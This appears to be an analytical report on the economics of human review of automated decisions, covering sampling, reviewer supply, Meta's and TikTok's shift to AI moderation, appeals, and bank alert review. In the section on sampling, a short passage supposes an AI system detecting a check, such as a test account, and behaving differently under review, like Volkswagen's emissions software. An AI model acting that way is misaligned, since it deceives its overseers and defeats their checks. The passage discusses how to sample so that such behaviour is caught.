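Sampling is harder to rely on when errors are rare but disastrous. Suppose one decision in a million causes a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $10 per decision, so a $2 review that catches 80% of these errors is well worth its cost. But a sample of 3,000 decisions has only a 0.3% chance of containing one. To show that the rate is below one in a million, reviewers would have to check three million cases without finding an error, at a cost of $6 million. A firm therefore has to rely on other evidence, such as tests built around the dangerous cases, or keep reviewing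 every decision that could cause such a loss.

Firms also need to spread their checks over time, because conditions change. A sample from January is a poor guide to a model that the supplier updated in March. Suppose a firm that makes ten million decisions a year checks 100 a day, for $73,000 a year, and investigates whenever it finds six or more errors in a day's sample. At a 2% error rate, it will have a false alarm about every two months. If the rate doubles to 4%, the firm will take nearly five days on average to notice, during which the system will make about 2,500 extra errors.

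An overall error rate can hide harm to a small group. If 1% of customers face a 20% error rate and everyone else faces 1.8%, the overall rate is still about 2%. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of those customers, too few for a reliable estimate. Checking about 250 of them would measure their error rate to within five points for $500, but the firm has to think to check that group separately.

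Finally, a sample misleads if the system behaves differently when someone is checking. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. An AI system might similarly detect a check from a test account or an unusual file format. Firms can reduce this risk by sampling real decisions after the system has made them, so that nothing in a case reveals whether a person will review it.

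## Can enough qualified reviewers be hired?

A firm can usually find more reviewers if the work takes a few weeks to learn and the firm employs only a small share of the people who could do it. When training takes years, a pay rise mostly moves existing reviewers between employers until new ones qualify.

The elasticity of labour supply is the percentage rise in the number of qualified people willing to do the work, divided by the percentage rise in pay that attracts them. If 10% more pay attracts 5% more people, the elasticity is 0.5.

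### What it costs to double a team

Suppose there are 200 qualified reviewers, each earning $40 an hour. A firm employs 100 of them and wants 200, while other employers keep the 100 they have. The pool then has to grow by half, to 300. At an elasticity of 0.5, pay must rise by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, to $90, and the firm has to pay that to its existing reviewers as well as the new ones. Its wage bill goes from $4,000 an hour to $18,000, or 4.5 times as much for twice as many people. In general,

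cost multiple = g × (1 + s(g − 1))^(1/ε)

where g is the factor by which the team grows, s the share of the pool it employs at the start, and ε the elasticity. The table shows the cost multiple for doubling a team at two illustrative elasticities.

| Share of the pool the firm employs | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| 10% | 2.42 | 2.10 |
| 50% | 4.50 | 2.45 |
| 100% | 8.00 | 2.83 |

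The bottom row also applies to small firms if they all expand at once. A bank with 1% of the country's analysts can double its team cheaply, but if every bank tries to, together they need twice as many analysts as the country has.

Hiring one more reviewer costs the firm that employs half the pool $80 an hour: $40 for the new reviewer and $40 in small raises for everyone else. A three-minute review by that person therefore costs $4 instead of $2. If an error costs $50 and reviewers catch 80% of errors, the chance of error needed to justify a review rises from 5% to 10%.

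### Moderators by language

Content moderators need little training, but they have to understand what they read. Meta (2025) reported how many reviewers it had for each official EU language in the first half of 2025, as the Digital Services Act requires. The table compares some of these numbers with Facebook's monthly users in the countries where people mainly speak each language. The comparison is rough because the reviewers also cover Instagram.

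| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users | Reviewers per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| German (Germany and Austria) | 635 | 37.1 million | 17 |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 9 |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 6 |
| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 million | 24 |
| Lithuanian | 11 | 2.2 million | 5 |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 3 |
| Maltese | 1 | Under 1 million | – |

Meta had three reviewers for Estonian and none for Irish. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time people before allowing for leave, so the Latvian and Estonian teams can't provide constant cover. Meta can spread some of the work across other teams, since about 4,600 reviewers worldwide handle material, such as nudity, that requires no particular language.

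A low number of reviewers for a country or language doesn't prove that qualified people are scarce. Lithuania has nearly as many Facebook users as Croatia but a fifth as many reviewers. The Media Leader reported that X had about as many Italian as Bulgarian moderators, although there are many Italian speakers and Italian posts were 78 times as common. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found that, relative to the volume of posts, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on X. The two companies hire from the same populations, so such a large difference suggests that their budgets matter more than the supply of speakers. *Inequalities and Content Moderation* similarly argues that companies put few resources into African markets that promise little profit.

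The companies reported all these counts themselves. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found data problems at all eight large platforms it examined, though its main tests did not cover staff numbers.

### Radiologists and other specialists

Radiology is the clearest example of a field where the supply of qualified reviewers grows slowly. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, the UK is short of 2,313 full-time consultants, or 32% of the number it needs. Specialist training takes 5.8 years on average, so a training place that opens now will produce a consultant in about 2032.

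The college represents radiologists and campaigns for more of them. Its shortfall figure is based on how many staff it thinks patients need, not how many jobs hospitals are trying to fill. The estimated shortfall was 33% in 2020, but vacancy rates in that period were 9% to 11%, according to Clinical Services Journal's *New reports show staff shortages continue to hold back cancer care*. There are also plenty of candidates for training, with about 11 applicants for each first-year post in 2025, up from four in 2013. In 2025, 38% of departments had a hiring freeze. Funding and training places limit the number of radiologists, so higher pay alone would do little to increase it and might mean hospitals could afford fewer.

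By Little's law, the number of people who must be in training equals the number who leave each year multiplied by the years it takes to train a replacement. About 3.1% of UK consultant radiologists leave the health service each year, and training takes 5.8 years, so a group of 100 needs about 18 trainees at any time (3.1 × 5.8), even if every trainee qualifies and stays. A team of 100 moderators who stay one year each and train for two weeks needs only about four trainees, even though moderators leave some 30 times as fast.

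There is less US data on claims adjusters, software engineers and financial-crime analysts. The government's vacancy survey counts openings by industry rather than occupation, and federal statistics have no separate category for financial-crime analysts. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, claims adjusters typically need a high school diploma and more than a year of on-the-job training. Software developers typically need a bachelor's degree, and senior engineers also need years of experience. The best reviewer of a code change is often someone who already knows the firm's code, and the firm can't hire such a person from a competitor at any wage.

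Recruiters and sellers of review software have an interest in claiming that qualified reviewers are scarce. One way to check is to see whether reviewers' pay is rising faster than pay for comparable work, as it should if employers are competing for too few people.

### Psychological harm

Keeping moderators may be harder than finding them. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a study for the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, covers moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. Moderators told the researchers that job advertisements had mentioned customer service or data annotation, and that the two weeks of training included none of the graphic material they would later see. They then had to review 700 to 1,000 cases a day. In some workplaces, time spent recovering from a disturbing video came out of the one-hour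 daily break.

Meta states that its contracts with outsourcing firms require psychological support, including individual sessions and a round-the-clock service. Those terms don't show what support moderators actually received, which some of them described in the interviews. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators over trauma from their work. The settlement covered more than 10,000 people, so it averaged about $5,000 each before legal fees.

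Interviews can establish that the harm occurs, but not how common it is or how many people leave because of it. Low turnover would not prove that the work is safe. Many of the moderators Elswah and colleagues interviewed felt pressure to stay despite their trauma, because other jobs were scarce and trainers had told them they were protecting their communities. An employer may therefore keep its moderators longer than is good for them, and perhaps longer than they can review attentively.

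### Offshoring and outsourcing

Companies find more reviewers by sending the work to countries with lower wages or to contractors that already have large workforces. *Inside content moderation* (Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, 2025) describes how platforms outsource large parts of their moderation. Workers in the Philippines provide some robotaxi assistance.

Cheaper reviewers can be worth hiring even if they catch fewer errors. Suppose a domestic reviewer costs $40 an hour and catches 80% of errors, while an offshore reviewer costs $5 an hour and catches 50%. A three-minute review costs $2.00 domestically and $0.25 offshore. If each uncaught error costs $50, offshore review is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 1%, compared with 5% for domestic review. Domestic review is the better choice only when the chance of error is above about 12%. If each uncaught error costs $500, that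 threshold drops to about 1.2%, so a firm might send routine cases offshore and keep cases where errors are expensive with domestic reviewers.

The lower detection rate in that example is an assumption, but there are good reasons to expect one. Elswah and colleagues found Tunisian moderators handling posts from the Gulf, in a dialect they knew less well. Kenyans handled most Kiswahili posts, including those from Tanzania, because contractors hired locally to avoid visa problems. For Quechua, one company sometimes used software to translate posts into Spanish before review. Translation can change the verdict. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, English speakers who read translated Mandarin posts judged their harmfulness differently from native Mandarin speakers. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, avoids many of these problems by matching moderators to posts from their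 own country, but it has only about three million users.

Outsourcing also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a bad decision. Contracts between platforms and contractors are usually secret, and many forbid moderators from saying which platform they work for. The platform may know little about how carefully the contractor's staff check each case.

In radiology, outsourcing adds fewer people than it appears to. UK hospitals spent £362 million in 2025 on outside companies, overtime and temporary staff to read scans, enough to pay about 3,000 full-time consultants. But the Royal College of Radiologists estimates that three in ten health service radiologists also work part-time for the outside companies, so some of this money buys extra hours from doctors the health service already employs. About 90% of department heads were concerned about extra work from outsourcing, such as double-checking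 reports. These are opinions gathered by a body that wants less outsourcing, and they do not measure how often the reports were wrong.

### The missing junior loop

AI could also reduce the future supply of reviewers by doing the work on which they used to learn. A senior lawyer can spot a bad contract partly because of the hundreds of simple ones they drafted as a junior. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this training the "Missing Junior Loop". In slightly simplified notation, their formula for a group's expertise, S, is

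change in S = δ × E^γ × (P + σV)^(1 − γ) − φS

E is time in education, P is time spent on routine work, and V is time spent on simulated practice. The fidelity σ, from 0 to 1, is how much an hour of simulation teaches compared with an hour of real work. The weight γ reflects how much the skill depends on theory, δ is the speed of learning, and φ is the rate at which expertise is lost. Because education and practice are multiplied together, study alone cannot produce an expert.

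If γ is 0.3 and AI takes over 90% of the routine work, then without simulation new expertise forms at 0.1^0.7, or about 20%, of the old rate, and the stock of expertise eventually shrinks to 20% of its old level. If simulation at half fidelity fills all the lost hours, both figures are about 66%. Full recovery would take two hours of simulation for each hour of lost work. The formula clarifies the argument but is not evidence for it, since Catalini and colleagues do not estimate these values for any occupation.

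The best-known evidence that junior jobs are disappearing is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month through payroll records from ADP. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three-fifths rose by about 10%. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers show no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from firms hiring less, and it was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

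Economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. They also acknowledge that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and that the pattern is weaker in national surveys. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other American and British studies that found similar falls in hiring.

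Studies of whole occupations find much smaller effects. In a 2025 paper, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents were common. The ADP records don't show widespread job losses either, since total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. These results are compatible with a fall in junior hiring, because juniors are a small part of any workforce.

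Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, the training loss so far would be moderate. With γ at 0.3, a 19% cut in routine work reduces new expertise by about 14%. The remaining juniors may also be learning less per hour, which employment data don't measure. Any shortage of experts would develop slowly. An occupation that lost 3.1% of its members a year and hired nobody would still have 73% of them after ten years.

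Three-quarters of UK radiology departments use AI, yet the number of doctors training in radiology has so far kept growing, by about 5% a year. Outsourcing may be harming their training more than AI is. More than half of department heads worry that it reduces training opportunities, possibly because outside companies get the simpler scans that beginners learn on.

### Displaced workers and simulated practice

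AI may also enlarge the pool of reviewers, because people who used to do a job by hand often know how to check it. If 100 suitable people lost other jobs, the firm in the opening example could double its team without raising pay. Some experienced moderators are already available, since Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between its two latest reports, according to Social Media Today. But in the ADP data, firms adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people. Most of the people they didn't hire are beginners, who would have to learn the work before they could review it.

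Simulated practice could help train reviewers. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to generate realistic cases tailored to each learner, which might teach faster than waiting for useful examples to turn up at work. A firm can also use its archives. A trainee who assesses a five-year-old loan application can find out immediately whether the borrower repaid, whereas a loan officer assessing a new one has to wait years. The trainer can also include far more errors than occur in real work.

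The main obstacle is finding someone to pay for the training. Trainees practicing on old cases produce nothing useful while they learn, unlike junior employees doing real work. At $40 an hour, six months of full-time practice costs about $41,600. That adds 51 cents to each three-minute review if the reviewer then stays for three years, or $1.53 if they leave after one.

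## What happened when content platforms replaced moderators with AI?

Meta and TikTok have sharply cut their number of human moderators. By Meta's own measurements, a slightly smaller share of its removals are now mistakes. Some Meta employees say moderation has become worse, particularly in languages other than English, but the published figures are not detailed enough to show whether it has.

TikTok removed more than 188 million videos worldwide between April and June 2026, over 97% of them automatically, according to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026). Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, and had 3,738 moderators there. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically, according to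 Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Meta's EU moderation staff, which also covers Instagram, fell by almost a quarter during 2026, to about 5,900.

Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that users had produced hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in three months. It had removed less than 1% of them, and had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them. Even so, wrongly removing 0.1% of 100 billion items would mean 100 million mistakes.

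### From classifier to appeal

Facebook's pipeline starts with automatic checks that need little computing power. Rate limits stop accounts that post faster than a person could, and matching software removes copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules. For new material, classifiers trained on labelled examples estimate the probability that a post breaks a rule. Depending on the result, the system leaves the post up, shows it to fewer people, removes it or sends it to a human reviewer. Reviewers first get the posts that are most dangerous, spreading fastest or most likely to break a rule.

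Classifiers work well on some violations and badly on others. In the first half of 2025, software made 99% of Facebook's spam removals in the EU and 94% of its nudity removals, but only 49% of those for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. Older tools had trouble with satire and changes in everyday language, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). For example, a classifier that has learned that a slur is usually hateful may remove a post in which a victim quotes it to complain. When drug dealers adopt a new code word, somebody has to collect and label examples before the classifier can recognise it.

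A large language model can handle many of these cases because it has learned how people use words in many settings. It can read the policy together with the post and its replies. The platform can change a rule by rewriting the model's instructions instead of training a new classifier. The model can also combine clues that seem harmless separately. In an example from Meta (2026), someone logged in to an account from a new location, then changed the password and edited the profile. Each step looked harmless to a human reviewer, but the AI system detected a takeover.

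Classifiers still screen posts first because they are much cheaper than language models. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023. At the 1.1 cents per decision worked out earlier for a mid-priced model, having a language model read them all would cost $660 million a month. If classifiers sent it only 1% of posts, the cost would be $6.6 million.

Meta first used language models to shorten the queue for human review. In 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, the models removed posts from the queue that they classified with high confidence as breaking no rule, which left moderators more time for likely violations. The next step was to use the models to decide cases that would otherwise have gone to a person. Users who disagree with a decision can appeal to Meta and then, in some cases, to the Oversight Board, which Meta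 set up to review its decisions. EU users can also go to an out-of-court dispute body or a court.

### How Meta replaced its reviewers

In May 2025 Meta wrote that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. By December it planned to move much of its review to these models over the next few years. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that on 19 March 2026 Meta announced it would rely less on outside vendors, which have included Accenture. Meta promised to switch only where AI had consistently done better than its existing methods. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

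In test results Meta announced in March, one AI system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. But Meta chose which results to publish, and several involved scams or impersonation, where an AI system can compare many technical clues. The results are weaker evidence of how well AI moderates satire or political insults.

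In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests, and that Meta wanted them to handle more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Accounts of that report disagree about when the models reached half. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* (The Decoder) dates the change to 2025, while *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives 50% as the level in June 2026. The second version fits Meta's statements better, because the company was still testing its more advanced models in December 2025 and said in March 2026 that it was beginning to deploy them. Language models could still have taken over some of the requests in 2025, when they were already clearing harmless posts from the queue.

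Hutchinson's headline also presents a share of tasks as a share of staff. If the tenth of cases left to people take four times as long as the rest, they account for 31% of the original review time, so Meta would still need about a third of its reviewers.

The Financial Times put the savings at billions of dollars a year, and its sources linked them to the cost of Meta's AI investments. Meta denies that money was the reason and cites quality instead. Reviewers' pay alone is unlikely to account for savings that large. Facebook reported roughly 15,000 reviewers in 2023. At $40 an hour, they would cost about $1.25 billion a year, and many earn far less. Savings of several billion would have to include other work, such as customer support, or reviewers Meta would otherwise have had to hire.

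### Meta's test results and its employees' accounts

Meta's main evidence is a set of internal tests in which its AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Employees gave the Guardian a very different account in November 2026, retold in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They described "skeleton teams", some with half or two-thirds of their former staff. They said the AI systems often removed legitimate posts because they missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that mistakes had become harder to fix. Meta rejected this account and cited the 13% and 10% figures as its latest results, although the press had reported the same figures in June.

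Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 70 in major languages and 30 in the rest. If AI makes 25% fewer mistakes in the major languages and 15% more in the others, the total falls to 87, which matches Meta's 13% improvement. Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. But it gave no results by language, so the coverage figure doesn't show how well the systems work in each one. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that cuts to safety staff do most harm in the Global South, where Meta's moderation was already weak, but it does not measure the new systems' performance there.

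The cost of each mistake matters as well. Suppose a wrongly removed post costs $5 and a wrongly closed account costs $500. If two of the reviewers' 100 mistakes are closed accounts and the rest are removed posts, the mistakes cost $1,490 in total. If five of the AI system's 87 mistakes are closed accounts and the rest are removed posts, the total is $2,910, nearly twice as much even though the system made fewer mistakes.

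Meta also hasn't said which posts it tested or which people the AI systems outperformed. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so it probably used those reviewers' decisions to score both the AI and ordinary moderators. Some moderators in the industry get less than 20 seconds an item. Comparing AI with moderators this rushed is fair if hurried review is the only alternative, but outperforming them doesn't show that AI is better than a person with enough time. It's also unclear which model Meta tested, since it had been using Google's Gemini and has told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark.

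The employees' accounts also have limits. They are anonymous and include no error rates, and employees whose colleagues have just lost their jobs may judge the AI harshly. But these employees see cases that never reach a public report.

Meta's regular statistics provide some evidence against a general collapse. Meta estimates precision, the share of removals that were correct, by having people label samples of removed posts. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. But precision covers only posts that Meta removed, and Meta's *Precision* (2025) says the measure does not yet cover every kind of enforcement.

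The best available measure of the violations Meta missed is prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to prohibited content. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to language models. The prevalence of graphic violence rose by 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, which Meta attributes to world events. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company's next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, so part of either change could come from the new method. The report also mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025.

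### TikTok's smaller workforce

TikTok has cut its EU moderators by 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, though the latest figure was 64 higher than six months earlier. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. The company has responded to criticism by saying that software already does 97% of its moderation. It reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today.

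The 97% automation rate is a share of removals, so it excludes videos that moderators review and decide to keep. In the EU, about 6.1 million removals in the first half of 2026 followed human review, or roughly 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators typically review hundreds of items a day, so the rate probably excludes most of their work.

If 2.4% of automated decisions are wrong, TikTok's software made about 2.3 million wrongful removals in the EU in those six months. Worldwide, TikTok reinstated 8.4 million of the 175 million videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. This reinstatement rate is twice the stated error rate, but it covers more countries and includes removals by people. Neither rate includes harmful videos that TikTok never removed. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok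 moderator, told Elton that human moderators were there to catch those videos.

### Appeals make users find the errors

In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) accepts that it is permanent, which makes appeals more important.

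With fewer reviewers, a platform depends more on its users to notice mistakes. Facebook users in the EU filed 2.25 million complaints about removed posts in the first half of 2025, and Meta restored 786,000 posts. If each complaint took five minutes, users spent about 188,000 hours complaining, or 14 minutes for every restored post. Meta could instead have paid reviewers to recheck removals. If each review cost $2, one removal in ten was wrong, and reviewers caught 80% of the mistakes, Meta would have paid $25 for each mistake found, or about $20 million to find 786,000.

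Appeals probably found only about a third of the errors. If 10% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals were wrong, it took down about 2.4 million posts by mistake. This is a rough estimate, because the 10% comes from Meta's later worldwide figures, and Meta notes that it sometimes restores posts it had removed correctly.

Reversal rates depend heavily on who brings the case. The table compares rates from Meta with those in the *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, the independent dispute body mentioned earlier, and in Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

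| Decisions counted | Share reversed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All automated actions, Facebook and Instagram in the EU | 4.1% | Meta |
| Facebook removals that users contested | 35% | Meta |
| All contested decisions, all platforms in the EU | 30% | Pingen |
| Contested removals that the independent body could examine | 52% | Appeals Centre Europe |
| Facebook posts left up, after a second complaint from the person who reported them | 10% | Meta |
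| Contested posts left up that the independent body could examine | 63% | Appeals Centre Europe |

The rates for contested cases are weak evidence about decisions in general, but the gap between 10% and 63% for posts left up is harder to dismiss. The independent body probably gets stronger cases, but it may also read Meta's rules more strictly than Meta does. Its figures exclude 7,378 default decisions, which it made in the user's favour because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Including them would raise its overall reversal rate from 59% to 88%, but they aren't evidence about accuracy.

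Comparisons between languages can also mislead. Meta later reversed 5.9% of automated removals of Slovenian posts, 6.4% of Estonian ones, 20.6% of Spanish ones and 23.1% of Italian ones. Meta had three Estonian reviewers and 343 Italian ones, so these rates are little evidence that the software was more accurate in languages with more reviewers. But Italian users may appeal more often.

Appeals also miss scam adverts that their targets don't recognise as scams, and posts in extremists' private groups, where nobody is likely to complain. Meta looks for faulty tools by tracking how often users appeal and win, so a faulty tool can look normal if users give up on appealing.

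Wrongly closed accounts are the hardest case. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that users who appeal often just get another AI decision, which seems to conflict with Meta's promise that people would make the final decision. A second AI system with similar training may well repeat the first one's mistake. The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025) reports that the European Commission had already provisionally found that Meta's appeals process made it hard for users to explain their objections. Meta disputes that it broke the law.

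Appeals to outside bodies offer limited help. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms supplied the content it needed in fewer than 150 of the cases it decided. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those cases. Its decisions take 65 days on average and don't bind the platforms. In the first half of 2025, Facebook implemented 32% of the decisions it received from such bodies.

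### Sparing people traumatic work

Automation can also protect moderators from harm, which error rates don't measure. Ouazar's work at TikTok included reviewing videos of rape, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and animal abuse. Meta plans to give AI more of the repetitive review of graphic content. Given the trauma that moderators have described, a platform could reasonably accept a few more mistakes to spare people this work.

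How much moderators benefit from AI depends on which posts it leaves for them to review. A moderator who checks 700 posts a day, 10% of them disturbing, sees 70 disturbing posts. If AI handles mostly harmless posts and the disturbing share of the remaining queue rises to 30%, fewer people would do the job, but each would see 210 disturbing posts a day. Moderators who lose their jobs lose their pay, often in places where other work is scarce.

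Some people will still have to view graphic posts even if AI makes every initial decision. Meta's precision estimates depend on people labelling samples of removed posts, including graphic ones.

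## Which bank alerts does a person still look at?

Bank analysts usually open every alert that money-laundering software raises, and they file about one report for every 25 alerts. But most transactions never raise an alert, so the software's settings determine how much a person sees. U.S. Bank and TD Bank based those settings on staffing and budgets, and both paid large penalties as a result. For card fraud, by contrast, a model approves or declines almost every payment within milliseconds, without human review, and customers soon report many of the frauds it misses.

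### From transaction to report

FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020) divides the work into six stages. The bank first runs a monitoring system, which may use fixed rules, statistical models or both. A typical rule looks for several cash deposits just under $10,000, because US banks must report cash transactions above that amount and criminals split deposits to stay below it. When the system raises an alert, an analyst decides whether it is a false positive. If it isn't, the analyst gathers the customer's records into a case, and a second reviewer decides whether the activity is suspicious enough to report. In the last two stages, the bank records its reasons for any decision not to file, then writes and files the reports.

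People often say that over 90% of alerts are false positives. The best source for this is the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, the 2018 survey of 19 banks that Mayer Brown cites. If each report came from a single alert, a ratio of 25 alerts per report means that 96% of alerts did not lead to a report.

That share is only approximate. One report can cover several alerts, which would make the true share lower, but the reports also included fraud cases while the alerts covered only money laundering, which would make it higher. Swift, the bank messaging network, gives a range of about 70% to 95% in a paper and warns that the data are hard to collect. A "false positive" here means only that the bank decided not to file a report, and usually nobody finds out whether the customer was laundering money.

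According to FinCEN, banks in the institute's survey filed reports on 42% of the alerts that became cases. Out of 1,000 alerts, about 95 become cases and 40 lead to reports. The table estimates how long this work takes. Compliance Services Group quotes a FinCEN order against another bank, whose analysts reviewed an average of 100 alerts a day, or one every 4.8 minutes. The times for reviewing and documenting cases come from FinCEN, and the hour for writing a report is an assumption.

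| Stage | Number | Minutes each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at an alert | 1,000 | 4.8 | 80 |
| Case review | 95 | 20 | 32 |
| Recording a decision not to file | 55 | 25 | 23 |
| Writing and filing a report | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The total is 175 hours, or 10.5 minutes an alert. At $50 an hour, each alert costs about $9, including $4 for the first look. This estimate is probably too low, since FinCEN penalised the bank whose analysts each reviewed 100 alerts a day for failing to report suspicious activity. The institute's later survey implied about 50 minutes an alert, or $42, but banks have an interest in a high figure. The true average is probably between the two.

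### U.S. Bank's alert limits

U.S. Bank's case shows what can happen when a bank sets its alert threshold according to how many analysts it has. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank set its software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month from at least 2009 until 2014, and capped alerts from the six rules that generated the most. In 2012 it had over $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found that the software had flagged over 57,000 customers and the bank had examined fewer than 100 of them.

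The bank had good evidence that the limits were too tight. From 2007 it ran below-threshold tests, in which investigators reviewed a sample of activity that had fallen just short of triggering an alert. If a threshold is set correctly, little of that activity should be worth reporting. In November 2011, staff concluded that half of the transactions tested over the past year had led to reports, about 12 times the average rate for alerts in the institute's survey. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, puts the share at 25% to 80% across the tests.

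Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the tests in April 2012. Its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had repeatedly warned against basing the amount of monitoring on the size of the staff, so bank officials hid the limits from the OCC. The chief compliance officer also deleted references to the limits from a presentation for the chief executive.

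When the bank later re-examined six months of activity, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more reports. That work would have cost about $1 million at $42 an alert, or $2.3 million at the institute's 21.41 hours per report. At that rate, the limits saved roughly $10 million to $23 million over five years.

The penalties came to $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). Prosecutors accounted for $528 million, including $75 million for the OCC, and FinCEN for another $70 million. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Even with the larger estimate of the savings, the limits would have saved the bank money only if the chance of being caught was below about 4%. But the penalties also covered other failures, such as not reporting a customer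 who ran an illegal payday lending business, so they overstate what the limits alone cost the bank.

### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank's problem began a stage earlier, because its software never checked most transactions. According to IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm" that barred year-to-year budget increases even as profits and risks grew. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence* puts the unmonitored share at 74% by value.

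The bank also had too few people to review the alerts it did raise. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) records a backlog of over 70,000 alerts in 2018. When a senior executive raised concerns the next year, the global head of anti-money laundering replied in part that the bank could look for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". Contractors helped with the backlog, but employees complained that the contractors' work was shoddy and created more confusion.

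Clearing alerts then moved the queue to account closures. Requests to close suspicious accounts rose by 62.5% in early 2019, and until about that summer one employee reviewed the requests for retail accounts. From 2018 to 2021, customers waiting for the bank to close their accounts received more than $5 billion.

More analysts would have shortened these queues, but even emptying them would not have revealed activity the software never checked. For example, the bank lacked the transaction codes needed to monitor 98% of domestic ACH transfers, the electronic payments that Americans use for wages and bills.

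TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay the Justice Department $1.89 billion. FinCEN's penalty was $1.3 billion. The OCC and the Federal Reserve imposed penalties of $450 million and $123.5 million, but these counted towards the other amounts (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The total was a little over $3 billion, more than the US bank's 2023 net income of $2.3 billion. Three criminal networks had moved over $670 million through the bank's accounts, and FinCEN found that it had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

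### Reducing the analysts' work

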